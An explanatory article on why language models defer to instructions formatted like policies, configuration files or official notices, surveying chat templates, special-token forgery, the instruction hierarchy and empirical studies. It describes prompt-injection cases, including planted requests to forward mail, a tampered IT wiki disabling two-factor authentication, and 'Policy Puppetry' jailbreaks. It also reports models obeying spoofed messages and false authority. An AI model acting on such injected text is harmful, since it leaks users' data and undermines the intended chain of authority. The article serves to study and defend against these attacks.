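# Why language models defer to text formatted like configuration or policy documents

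## How a language model receives messages from different parties

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give an instruction more weight when it looks official. The instruction may be enclosed in tags, laid out like a settings file, written as numbered clauses of a company policy, or placed under a line that claims to come from an administrator. A model shows deference to format when such formatting makes it more likely to comply, even though the text's content and the channel it arrives through stay the same. This matters in practice because a single model now reads text from several parties during one task, including strangers to its user, and many models can act on what they read by sending email or changing files.

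### Tokens and the context

A language model computes what is likely to come next in a text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens (common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model has a vector for each number, which is a list of values adjusted during training, and it starts its computation from these vectors. To produce a reply, the model chooses one token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence.

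The context is all the text that a model reads before it writes its next word. In an ordinary chat product, it contains standing instructions from the company that built the product, the user's questions, the model's earlier answers, and any documents or search results the software has fetched. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes all of this as one continuous stream of tokens, which in recent models also includes the model's own written-out reasoning. The standard design has no separate input for commands, even after chat training. According to *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens.

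### One conversation, written out

Because the model receives all its input as a single sequence, the software has to mark who supplied each part. It gives each message a role, which is a label such as system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The assistant is the model, and a tool is any outside program the model can call, such as a web browser or a calendar. A chat template, a fixed set of rules that comes with the model, then turns the labelled messages into one token sequence.

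Suppose a public library runs an assistant that summarises web pages. The library's developer has written a standing instruction to use plain English and stay under a hundred words. A reader, who is the user, asks for a summary of a page on the history of a local bridge. The model requests the page from its browser tool, the tool returns the text, and the model writes the summary.

Markers differ between models, so here START stands for the marker that opens a message, BODY for the one between the label and the content, and END for the one that closes the message. The template first adds START, "developer", BODY, the library's instruction and END, then START, "user", BODY, the reader's question and END. The model's request for the page comes next, in the same format with the label "assistant", followed by the full text of the web page, including advertisements, with the label "tool". Finally,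 the template adds START and "assistant". The model continues from there, and the text it generates before producing END is the summary.

Hugging Face warns that without the unfinished last message, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Models also depend on their own markers. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B. One puts markers around each user message and the other names the speaker before each message, and both would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Markers vary enough that *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a paper on experiments that put identical text under different role labels, documents the opening and closing markers model by model.

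Developers call their standing instructions the system prompt, and many products label these instructions "system". For gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models, OpenAI uses two messages instead. According to *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of the company's guide to the format, the system message holds facts about the set-up, such as the date the model's knowledge ends, while the developer message holds what people usually mean by a system prompt. In the example conversation that OpenAI publishes with its software for this format, the system message consists largely of short lines that pair a setting with its value. The developer message contains headings, function definitions and a single request, to always answer in riddles. Genuine instructions from the top of the ranking can therefore look much like a configuration file.

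A role label records the channel through which a text entered the context, not who wrote it. For example, a page about a bridge may come through the tool channel, but its author could be a historian, an advertiser or a prankster. Similarly, a user who pastes in a letter from a landlord puts the landlord's words into the user channel. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observe that developers of summarising tools typically put their own instruction and the text to be summarised into one message, with no marker between them. They advise developers to keep the instruction in the system message and supply the text separately. Authority is distinct from both channel and authorship. It is the weight an instruction should have, given who issued it and what that party is entitled to decide. Software can only approximate authority, by ranking the roles.

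### Special tokens and their typed look-alikes

A web page can contain any characters, including those used to display a START marker. If the tokenizer turned those characters into the real marker, the page's author could close the tool message early and open a false one in the user's name. Designers of chat templates therefore use special tokens. *LLMON* (2026), a proposal for a markup language for models, defines these as character sequences that the tokenizer treats as indivisible. The tokenizer gives each one its own number and never merges it with its neighbours.

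When the same characters appear in a message, the software can encode them as ordinary text instead. The programmer Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, tried both encodings with the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The marker that opens the assistant's turn became the single token 32001 with one encoding and six ordinary tokens with the other. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice for Qwen3, whose twelve-character opening marker becomes either one special token or six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same characters, so a person reading the logs cannot tell them apart. But the model receives different numbers and therefore different vectors, and the special token's vector appeared at every genuine message boundary in the model's later training.

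Where the software follows this rule, only the chat template can insert a special token, so the token sequence contains a record of the channel that no outside author can forge. The software would have this information even without the special tokens, because it assembled the messages. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the program that runs the model always has access to the true role of every message.

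Much software breaks the rule. Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the weakness to SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Willison expected Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates to handle typed markers safely, but he wanted confirmation. Two years later Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, took the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and tested the 256 that had a chat template and a tokenizer they could test. They placed marker text inside a user message, and by default all 256 tokenizers turned it into the real special token. In 99.6 per cent of cases this also happened through the template function that serving software calls.

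An optional setting makes the tokenizer split typed markers into ordinary tokens. It covers only markers that the model's publisher has registered as special, and many publishers leave out those around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. Zhan and colleagues found this gap for tool markers in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. Because of such gaps, 56.6 per cent of the models remained open to forgery with the setting on, including 84.7 per cent of the Qwen models but none of the few from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

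Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that separates the tokenizer's two jobs. The template layer writes the markers' numbers directly, while message content passes through a copy of the tokenizer that lacks the table linking marker text to marker numbers, so no typed string can produce a marker. The method also leaves the message intact, whereas a filter that deletes suspicious strings would damage, for example, a programmer's question about chat templates.

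All these figures are for models whose markers and tokenizers are public. A company that serves a closed model runs the tokenizer on its own servers and can enforce the separation there. Edelman and colleagues treat this enforcement as a normal part of a modern chat template.

Even if a chat template correctly labels the source of every message, it cannot enforce those labels the way an operating system can deny a program access to protected memory, regardless of what the program contains. The template only adds tokens to the sequence, and how those tokens affect the reply depends on what the model has learned to do with them.

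A model could easily identify the sender of a passage by looking back to the most recent special token that opens a message and reading the role word after it. Edelman and colleagues construct a network with only two layers that does this. The first layer records, at each role word, whether a genuine special token comes directly before it. The second looks back for the most recent role word preceded by such a token. But they argue that training will not necessarily produce this circuit, because other clues, such as the style of a message, also identify the sender almost perfectly in ordinary training conversations.

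### Learning from documents, then from conversations

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. The training documents include manuals, statutes, terms of service, settings files and transcripts of dialogue, each with its own format and usual continuation. They usually do not contain the special tokens of a chat template, so the model sees many official notices before it sees its first role label.

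Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on conversations formatted with the chat template, which teaches it what the special tokens are for: an answer should follow the marker and label that open an assistant message. In later rounds, developers typically reward the replies that human raters or automatic graders prefer. In the usual procedure, as Edelman and colleagues describe it, developers correct the model only on the assistant's messages. The model isn't directly trained to identify who sent the others. It learns to distinguish a user's message from a tool's output only to the extent that doing so helps it produce the right reply.

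### Whose instruction wins

Early chat models learned to follow instructions but not to choose among them, which made them easy to hijack. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles that determines which instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict, and a way to train models to follow it. The hierarchy ranks system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. The guide to gpt-oss uses the same order but adds developer messages between system and user messages.

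The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the model should follow both instructions because they are compatible. If the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar, the model should follow the developer's instruction instead. Wallace and colleagues were stricter about text from the web. In their first version, they trained the model to ignore any instruction it found while browsing. Ye and colleagues similarly say that the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions.

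OpenAI has since built the idea into its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority. No developer or user can override the hard rules at the top, but many other rules are only defaults, so a user who asks for a comic roast should generally get one despite a default against abuse. In the version of October 29, 2026, as described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also asks models to look beyond literal instructions to what people intend. To do this well, a model has to use the content of the conversation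 as well as the role labels, and that content is also where a misleading cue would appear.

Prompt injection is text from a low-authority channel that gets a model to treat it as an instruction. Suppose the page about the bridge includes a request for any AI system that summarises it to answer in capital letters. The request is inside the tool message, between its BODY and its END, and neither the library nor the reader wants the model to follow it. A model that treats the page as material to summarise will write in normal type and may remark on the odd request. If the model answers in capitals, the injection has worked. Capitals would have been correct if the reader had asked for them, so the model cannot decide whether to comply from the content of the request alone.

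Wallace and colleagues call this kind of injection indirect because it arrives in third-party material. They call an injection direct when the user of an application types it in. A jailbreak aims to get past the safety behaviour that a developer has trained into the model, and it need not conflict with any earlier instruction in the context. An injected instruction to use capitals is harmless, but an assistant with access to a mailbox can receive, by the same route, an instruction to forward private email.

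In the library's case, the input contains enough information for a model to identify the sentence's source, since it has a genuine marker, the label "tool", and no genuine END until the page is over. But Ye and colleagues find that models judge a text's source largely by how it sounds, even when the label contradicts this. Edelman and colleagues got models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 to act on imitation user messages inside tool results, although the tokenizer had turned every false marker into ordinary text. The models could have identified each imitation by checking the real markers, but the text's appearance influenced them more than the label on the message that contained it.

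## What counts as deferring to format rather than to a legitimate instruction

A model is often right to follow an official-looking instruction, such as a company policy with numbered clauses that a developer puts in the system prompt. A single reply therefore cannot show whether the model deferred to format. Determining that requires comparing the reply with what the model would have done if the same request had arrived through the same channel in plain words.

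### Measuring the effect

To measure deference to format, an experimenter picks a request and a channel, writes the request once in plain words and once in official-looking form, and runs the model many times on each version. If C(form, channel) is the share of runs in which the model complies, then deference in that channel is

D(channel) = C(official, channel) − C(plain, channel).

Deference to format is the causal effect of a text's form on whether a model obeys it, which an experimenter can measure by changing only the form. Counting how often models obey official-looking text in everyday use would not measure this effect, because such text comes from developers more often than casual text does and probably makes reasonable requests more often. Models would therefore have good reason to follow it more.

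This example returns to the library assistant that summarises web pages. The assistant receives a request to end its summary with a list of related pages. In one pair of tests, the request is part of the web page, which reaches the model through the tool channel. In the other pair, the reader types it. The figures below are invented.

| Channel | Plain wording | Policy-like wording | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
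| Tool (text of the web page) | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| User (typed by the reader) | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

Deference in the tool channel is 30 points. Part of that may be harmless, because policy wording is often more precise than casual wording, and a model complies more readily when a request spells out what to do and when. In the user channel, the reader is entitled to ask for the list, so the 5-point rise there plausibly comes from clarity. If clarity adds the same 5 points on the web page, subtracting them (a difference-in-differences estimate) leaves 25 points that clearer wording does not explain.

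The 5-point rise in the user channel may understate the effect of clarity where there is more room for improvement, because compliance there starts at 80 per cent and can rise by at most 20 points. Even a 20-point effect would leave 10 of the tool channel's 30 points unexplained. But the channels look much more alike when measured by the share of failures that the policy wording turns into compliance, which is 30 of 95 in the tool channel (32 per cent) and 5 of 20 in the user channel (25 per cent). A third version of the request, in plain words exactly as specific as the policy, would avoid this problem. If the policy wording still gets more compliance than this version on the web page, precision cannot be the reason.

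A model can score low on this measure and still be unsafe. If it followed 90 per cent of the instructions on web pages regardless of their format, it would show no deference to format but would be very easy to hijack. The score can also be negative, if training has made a model warier of policy language on a web page than of a casual aside. Both compliance rates are therefore worth reporting along with the difference between them.

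The hardest part of testing for deference to format is keeping the content the same. Putting a request into a numbered clause changes only the layout, but replacing "please" with "must" changes both the register and the strength of the demand. Attributing the request to the IT department adds a claim about its author, and a deadline or penalty adds a reason to comply. An experimenter has to vary these cues one at a time to learn which ones matter, because changing them all at once can show only their combined effect.

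### Reasons and facts

A model may also comply because of the reason a text gives. Suppose the page about the bridge includes a request for summaries in capital letters and an explanation that many of its readers have poor eyesight. If the explanation raises compliance just as much in a chatty sentence as in a numbered clause, then the model is responding to the reason rather than the format. Complying could still be a mistake, since the page has no authority over how the library's assistant writes. But the mistake would be about whose reasons count, and making models warier of official formatting would not fix it.

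Factual claims are different, because an official format can be good evidence that they are true. A notice on the city council's website is a better source for a bridge's closing times than an anonymous comment, so a model that relies on the notice is using its sources sensibly. If the notice also says that pedestrians must use the east footpath, a model that tells the reader so is reporting a rule, whereas it would be obeying one if it sent readers to the council's payment page because the notice required AI assistants to do so.

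Reporting and obeying can be hard to tell apart when a model acts on what it reads. Suppose a web service returns a message that it is overloaded and that callers must wait sixty seconds. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools) should wait, because the message contains a fact about the service and waiting lets the agent finish the user's task. It should also wait if the message is worded informally.

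However, the factual route also has dangers. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who has mentioned their income and social security number asks about a tax credit. A web page recommends an instant eligibility check through a link that contains both figures. The page only offers advice, but a model that followed the link would send the user's private data to a stranger. In OpenAI's preferred response, the model keeps looking for a legitimate source.

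### Channel, author and authority can all differ

The same sentence can have different authority depending on how it reaches the model. Suppose the library's developer writes "keep answers under a hundred words". In the developer message, the sentence has the developer's authority. If the library prints it in a public style guide and a reader pastes it into the chat as a request, it has only a user's authority. If the browser tool fetches it from a web page, it has no authority of its own, even though the developer wrote it.

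A role label does not always show who wrote a message. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI uses the user role for what end users send and as a "catch-all" for other data the model is meant to receive. Developers may also send messages labelled "assistant" that the model did not generate.

A text can gain authority through delegation, when a party that already has authority tells the model, through its own channel, to act on that text. A user who writes "follow the checklist on this page" has delegated authority to the checklist. A statement on the page that the checklist is mandatory, or that the user has already approved it, is only a claim of authority. Evidence of delegation must come from outside the text that gains authority, so official wording within the text cannot provide it.

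### The developers' written rules

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec turns these distinctions into a procedure. The model first collects the instructions that might apply from the Model Spec itself and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the authority level of the section or message that contains it. The model then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. Everything else has no authority by default, including tool output, the assistant's own earlier messages, file attachments, images, and quoted text in any message.

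Quoted text here includes words in quotation marks, anything in JSON, XML or YAML (three notations that programs use for data and settings), and anything in a special block for untrusted text. The model must treat instructions inside such text "as information rather than instructions to follow", unless someone with authority has used unquoted text to delegate authority to the quoted text. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in the special block where they can, and otherwise in one of the three notations, because without a visible boundary it can be extremely hard for a model to distinguish an outsider's instructions from the developer's.

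A model shouldn't treat quoted text as an instruction, even when the quotation appears in a message that ranks above the user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam and includes the comment in quotation marks. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is not spam. The model should still classify the comment as spam, even though it appears in the developer's own message.

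Under this rule, format can only reduce a text's authority. Settings syntax is supposed to mark a text as data, so a model that complies more with a web page's request because it looks like a settings file is doing the opposite of what the rule requires. But genuine instructions come in many formats. For example, OpenAI's example system message for gpt-oss resembles a settings file, while the 2025 text in Anthropic's *System prompts*, a published collection of Claude's standing instructions, is ordinary third-person prose. One sentence in it describes Claude as not using emojis unless the person asks for them or has just used one. A reader couldn't tell from appearance alone that these two texts have similar authority.

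OpenAI's shorter summaries are easier to misread than the Model Spec. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks tool output last and allows a model to follow a lower-priority instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher-priority constraint. One could read this as permission to follow a web page's request for capital letters, since the request conflicts with nothing. The Model Spec rules out that reading because it gives a tool result no authority unless someone delegates authority to it.

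Under these rules, labeling text as coming from the model's developer also gives it no extra authority. According to OpenAI, system-level instructions can come only from OpenAI, through the Model Spec, its detailed policies or a system message. A user message written as a notice from OpenAI is therefore still a user message. No message in a conversation, including a genuine system message, can turn off the top-level rules, which only the Model Spec and its policies can set. In another worked example, the model receives a system message describing a special safety-testing mode in which it should ignore every safety policy. The model should still refuse the prohibited request that follows.

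All this wording dates from October 2025, a year before the latest revision. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking, "fundamentally unchanged". He noted that third-party manipulation is now a separate risk category, and that the duty to control side effects has moved from the fixed top level to a level that users can override. The revision also adds a section on context, which covers memories, files and tool results. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that preferences a model infers from such material must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

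For Claude, the corresponding document is Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have and is central to its training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document. A model that works from character has to judge for itself whether a claim to speak for an operator or for Anthropic is believable. Mowshowitz specifically discusses claims of authority and prompt injections in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

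Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Only tests can show how often models make the errors the documents define.

### Settings files, emails and notices

Suppose a user pastes a YAML settings file for a text editor and writes "apply this". By default, the model should treat the file as data, but the user has asked for the settings to be applied. A model that applies them is therefore following the user, regardless of the file's format or author. The request covers only what the user could reasonably have had in mind, though. If one line of the file would send every document to an unfamiliar address, "apply this" is weak evidence that the user wants that. To test for deference to format here, an experimenter would write that line as a setting in one version and as a casual remark in the other, then compare how often the model acts on it.

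When a developer delegates limited authority to quoted text, a model can also err by ignoring all of that text. In OpenAI's example, a shop's developer passes on a customer's quoted preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences ask for a thank-you line at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should refuse free shipping but still add the thank-you line, and OpenAI counts omitting the line as a violation too.

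Users often paste text without marking where it begins or ends. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with an email that summarises an article on productivity. The pasted article ends with a postscript containing a request to search the user's mailbox and send the results to an outside address. Everything is in the user channel, and nothing is in quotation marks. OpenAI asks the model to infer where the article begins and treat it as quoted. The model should draft the email, point out the odd request, and send nothing unless the user asks again. Because the channel alone does not settle authority here, the model has to judge who wrote the text from its content and style, both of which a forger can imitate.

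A company policy quoted in an email can bind the user without being an instruction to the model. Suppose a supplier writes that, under company policy, customers must pay all invoices into a new account within seven days, and the user asks for a summary. A good summary would include the policy, which might be genuine and might even bind the user under a contract, but the user decides whether to pay. If the user writes "draft a reply that follows the policy she quotes", the model can base the reply on the policy, but the user has not authorized it to make the payment.

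According to Cornelißen, the October 2026 Model Spec includes a similar case. An agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first when the bank details on a bill change. The standing permission covers routine bills, and new bank details are a reason to check whether it still applies. Official wording shouldn't make the agent less likely to ask, because a fraudster can write in the same style as an accounts department.

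When a tool result contains an official notice that nobody asked the model to follow, the model may report the notice but should not carry it out. The case is harder when the user has pointed the model to the source. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that the IT department has updated its procedures on an internal wiki and asks the model to implement them. Someone has tampered with the page, which now mixes ordinary security rules with directives to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Although the user did delegate the task and the page is on the company's real wiki, OpenAI wants the model to notice that these directives contradict normal security practice and to ask for confirmation before it changes anything.

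In the wiki case, the genuine and planted rules look alike, so the model can't use format to tell them apart. It has to judge whether the user would have wanted this particular step, and how much harm the step would do if not. OpenAI gives the same advice for instructions in tool output generally, regardless of how official they look. A model should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. It should ask about any that the user may have intended but that could have serious side effects. Otherwise, it should act on its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer.

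### Repository instruction files

Coding agents have to follow some of the documents they find. Many software projects now include a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that describes how an AI agent should work there. The agent typically reads it as a file, so an agent that gave no weight to file contents would disregard it. OpenAI treats this as implicit delegation, because a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow such files and relevant code comments.

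For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 84 instruction files from 64 popular public repositories in May 2026, favoring AI-agent projects created after 2025. They split the files into 2,116 statements that each made a single claim or set a single constraint. They counted a statement as a policy if it required, forbade or set conditions on something an agent does, and as a description otherwise. For example, a rule against pushing changes directly to the main branch is a policy, while a note that the server uses a certain framework is a description. AI agents labeled the statements, and human reviewers confirmed the labels on a sample of 100.

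By this count, 64 per cent of the statements were policies. The share was 87 per cent in material on the development process but only 23 per cent in material on architecture, which mostly describes how the code is laid out. It also ranged from zero in one repository to 97 per cent in another. An agent that treated every instruction file only as background information would therefore miss most of what project owners put there, and in some projects nearly all of it.

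The study does not show that agents should obey every such file. The sample contains only popular projects that have one, and the researchers classified sentences without asking who was entitled to write them. An attacker's file could contain the same mixture of rules and descriptions. Some of the rules also depend on a higher authority. Of the 1,127 policies that software could check against an agent's commands, files or network connections, Zheng and colleagues found that 9.4 per cent depended on the current request or on a permission given during the session. One example forbids updating a project's dependencies, the outside code it relies on, without approval. An agent can't follow that rule without knowing who may give approval, and a claim of approval in another file would not be enough.

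OpenAI suggests judging how far to trust a file by where it came from. An AGENTS.md file in the current working directory probably deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. A file's location is a different kind of evidence from its headings, because whoever writes a file chooses its headings, while the software that opens it can report where it was found. An agent can therefore use the location without relying on anything written in the file.

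Location is still only a proxy for authority. If a user downloads a stranger's project and asks an agent to fix a bug, the project's AGENTS.md will be in the right place, but the user will never have dealt with its author. The user probably wants the agent to follow the stranger's rules on code style and testing, but probably not a rule to upload passwords. Even in the user's own project, the user may not have written the file, because AI agents increasingly maintain these files themselves, as Zheng and colleagues note.

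One system that enforces rules in the operating system, outside the model, ranks them by timing. Any rule that a privileged process loads before the agent starts ranks above the agent's own rules, regardless of how it is worded or whether a person or another AI system wrote it. The agent can add restrictions later but cannot loosen the ones it started with.

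## Which features of official-looking text change what models do

A notice from a company's IT department usually has several official-looking features: headings and numbered clauses, formal wording, and the department's name. It may also appear near the top of the context. Any of these cues could make a model more likely to act on the notice, and they call for different remedies. Software can strip the markup from a web page, for example, but it can't easily remove a formal tone. Researchers have tested each cue, though usually together with some other change, and the size of the effect varies widely across cues and models.

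### Markup and settings syntax

According to SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*, the security firm HiddenLayer reported in April 2025 that prompts resembling policy files weakened the safeguards of all the major models of the time. HiddenLayer also reported that the prompts did not need the strict syntax of any policy language. A successful attack alone doesn't show how much its format contributed.

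In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) compared natural-language and JSON versions of a real policy. Their system screens the messages that programmers send to coding agents, to prevent leaks of passwords and confidential data. A language model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, reads a policy file in its system prompt and decides whether to allow each message, block it or hold it for review. In results from August 2026, on the same 927 messages, the model was right 96.8 per cent of the time with the natural-language version and 90.7 per cent with the JSON version.

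However, the natural-language file also looked like an official document, with headed sections, bulleted rules and twelve worked examples. The size of the gap is uncertain too. The natural-language policy stopped 96.5 per cent of the 368 sensitive messages, against 92.7 per cent for JSON, but it also wrongly stopped 3.0 per cent of the harmless ones, against 1.3 per cent. That is about 30 wrong decisions for natural language and 34 for JSON, yet JSON's accuracy of 90.7 per cent implies 86 errors. The other 52 may be answers of "review" or replies in the wrong format. If only stopping and allowing count, the advantage of natural language shrinks to about half a percentage point.

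HiddenLayer's attack and Park and colleagues' system both gave the model text recognisable as a policy. The attack worked without strict syntax, and strict syntax did not make the model apply the genuine policy more accurately. This suggests that the type of document a text resembles matters more than its notation, but neither result establishes this, because neither study compared a policy with an ordinary remark making the same request. The results also concern different outcomes. HiddenLayer tried to get past safeguards, while Park and colleagues measured how accurately a model applied rules from a party entitled to set them, which depends on understanding the rules as well as giving them weight. A direct test would write one request as a policy and as a casual remark, put each into both prose and JSON, and send all four versions through the same channel.

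Park and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret JSON as data rather than as instructions. That would fit OpenAI's rule that text in JSON has no authority by default. But Park and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the model may instead apply rules more easily when they are written as sentences.

Markup gave no general benefit in a broader test, reported in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026). Eliav gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 simple rules about such things as word counts, required words and opening phrases. The same rules appeared as Markdown (a light markup with headings and bullets), plain text, continuous prose or a table. No model did reliably better with Markdown, and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters did reliably better with plain text. Once there were 80 rules, no model ever followed them all in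 any format. With 160 rules, moving them between the system prompt and the user's message mattered at least as much as reformatting them in four of the five models, and the better place varied by model.

No other instructions conflicted with these rules, so Eliav measured how well models carry out legitimate instructions, not whose instructions they follow. Still, if headings and bullets made models give any instruction more weight, Markdown would probably have shown some advantage.

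Formatting can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to authority. According to Eliav, Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that changes in spacing, separators and capitals could move accuracy by up to 76 points on some models. Eliav had models look up facts in a long fictional reference work, and at 128,000 tokens one model's accuracy varied by 48 points between formats. The best format for one model was the worst for another. A model might therefore follow a long policy less often when it is in a table only because the model fails to find the relevant clause. To attribute a difference to official appearance, an experimenter would also need to test a version of the text with formatting that is equally unusual but doesn't look official.

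### Official register

Formal documents usually contain different claims from informal ones, which makes the effect of register hard to isolate. This problem affects a large medical study that Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a statement from Mount Sinai, which led the study, describes three kinds of test material: real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added to each, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. The models accepted false information from about 32 per cent of the material overall, including almost 47 per cent of the hospital notes and 9 per cent of the Reddit posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Reuters reports that twenty models were tested and Mount Sinai reports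 nine, and neither lists their versions.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between notes and posts can't establish this, because the false claims were different. A common health myth has usually been publicly corrected many times, and a model may have been trained on those corrections, but nobody has yet corrected a newly invented recommendation. The invented recommendation also sat among accurate clinical details, and a hospital note is better evidence about treatment than an anonymous post. In one of the altered notes, a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet is told to drink cold milk. Putting that advice in a Reddit post, and a Reddit myth in a discharge note, would show how much of the 38-point difference comes from the document and how much from the claim.

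An earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), found that a web page's style had little effect on whether models adopted its answer. The experiment used real pages that give conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question mattered much more than its style. Scientific references and a confident tone tended to have a neutral or negative effect.

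*MillStone* (2025), a paper on how open-minded language models are, raises the objection that this experiment's prompts may have pushed the models strongly towards one answer. It also cites a contrary finding by Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), who raised a text's rank in AI-powered search results by adding statistics and quotations. The findings are compatible, because statistics add content as well as an air of authority, and a search engine can rank a page highly without treating its claims as true.

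All this work concerns factual claims. For instructions, the style of a model's own reasoning has a large effect. Ye and colleagues' injections worked far less often after the researchers removed that style, though it isn't official in the ordinary sense. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, August 2026) provides closer evidence on official wording. The researchers gave eight models a system message and a user message that conflicted, for example over whether to answer in JSON or in plain English. They wrapped the system's instruction in five styles and the user's in five, and ran all 25 combinations on 50 tasks and 41 kinds of conflict.

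One of the system styles described the instruction as part of a locked configuration with absolute priority. In gpt-oss-20b, this raised the share of replies that followed the system message by 27 percentage points compared with the bare instruction, but in Llama-3.1-8B it made almost no difference. The rise in gpt-oss-20b was not an error, because the text was in the system message and did have priority. The wording also explicitly claimed precedence and banned exceptions, so the result does not show the effect of tone alone.

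The difference between the two models may come from how they treat the system message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b followed an instruction more often when it was in the system message than when it came first in a user message that also contained a conflicting instruction. Llama-3.1-8B followed the instruction less often when it was in the system message, and followed the system message in only a tenth of all conflicts. Official wording may therefore strengthen the system message's effect in a model that already prioritizes it and do little in a model that mostly ignores it, but this is a guess based on only two models.

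One style of user message presented the request as an update to the system's instructions. Averaged over the eight models, however, a blunt demand to disregard earlier instructions lowered compliance with the system message the most, so sounding official was not the most effective way to override an instruction. The blunt demand left compliance at 2 per cent or less in the two Llama models, while Gemma-4-31B continued to follow the system message at a high rate in all 25 combinations.

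### Named offices, experts and sources

Attributing a claim to a trusted source has a much larger effect on most models. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026), Kumar and Chopra tested eight models on trivia questions that each model could answer correctly. They then repeated the questions with a short note that attributed a particular wrong answer to "the verified source", without naming the source or giving evidence. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Qwen3.5-27B, switched from the correct answer to the suggested wrong answer in 45 to 88 per cent of cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers.

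Kumar and Chopra also varied how authoritative the note sounded in the five open models. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the verified source changed the most, although two intermediate wordings did not always fall in order between them. Since every note named the same wrong answer, the presence of a suggestion cannot explain the differences. But some of the effect may be a reasonable response to stated confidence, because writers tend to hedge when they are unsure.

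A verified source had more influence on the models than a user who claimed expertise. Kumar and Chopra measured how often a model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. For gpt-oss-20b, this happened on 75 per cent of questions when the verified source endorsed the wrong answer and on 25 per cent when the self-described expert did. The figures were 72 and 52 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, and 69 and 35 per cent for OLMo-3.1-32B.

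The models also process these two cues partly separately. Kumar and Chopra examined activations, the values a model computes between its input and its output, and found one pattern that accompanies a source's endorsement and another that accompanies a user's. In these three models, removing the source pattern cut agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user pattern cut it by at most 11. Training a model to agree less with its users may therefore leave its deference to sources largely intact. The separation isn't complete, since in OLMo-3.1-32B removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user pattern did.

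The name of an office can also influence which of two claims a model accepts when it has no other basis for choosing. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. They first measured how likely the model was to choose each answer without any source, then attributed the tables to different sources and measured the change. To keep the models from relying on prior knowledge or style, they took fictional people and other entities from an existing dataset, altered one detail in each pair, made up the sources and gave both tables the same layout. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. An academic title had only a weak effect.

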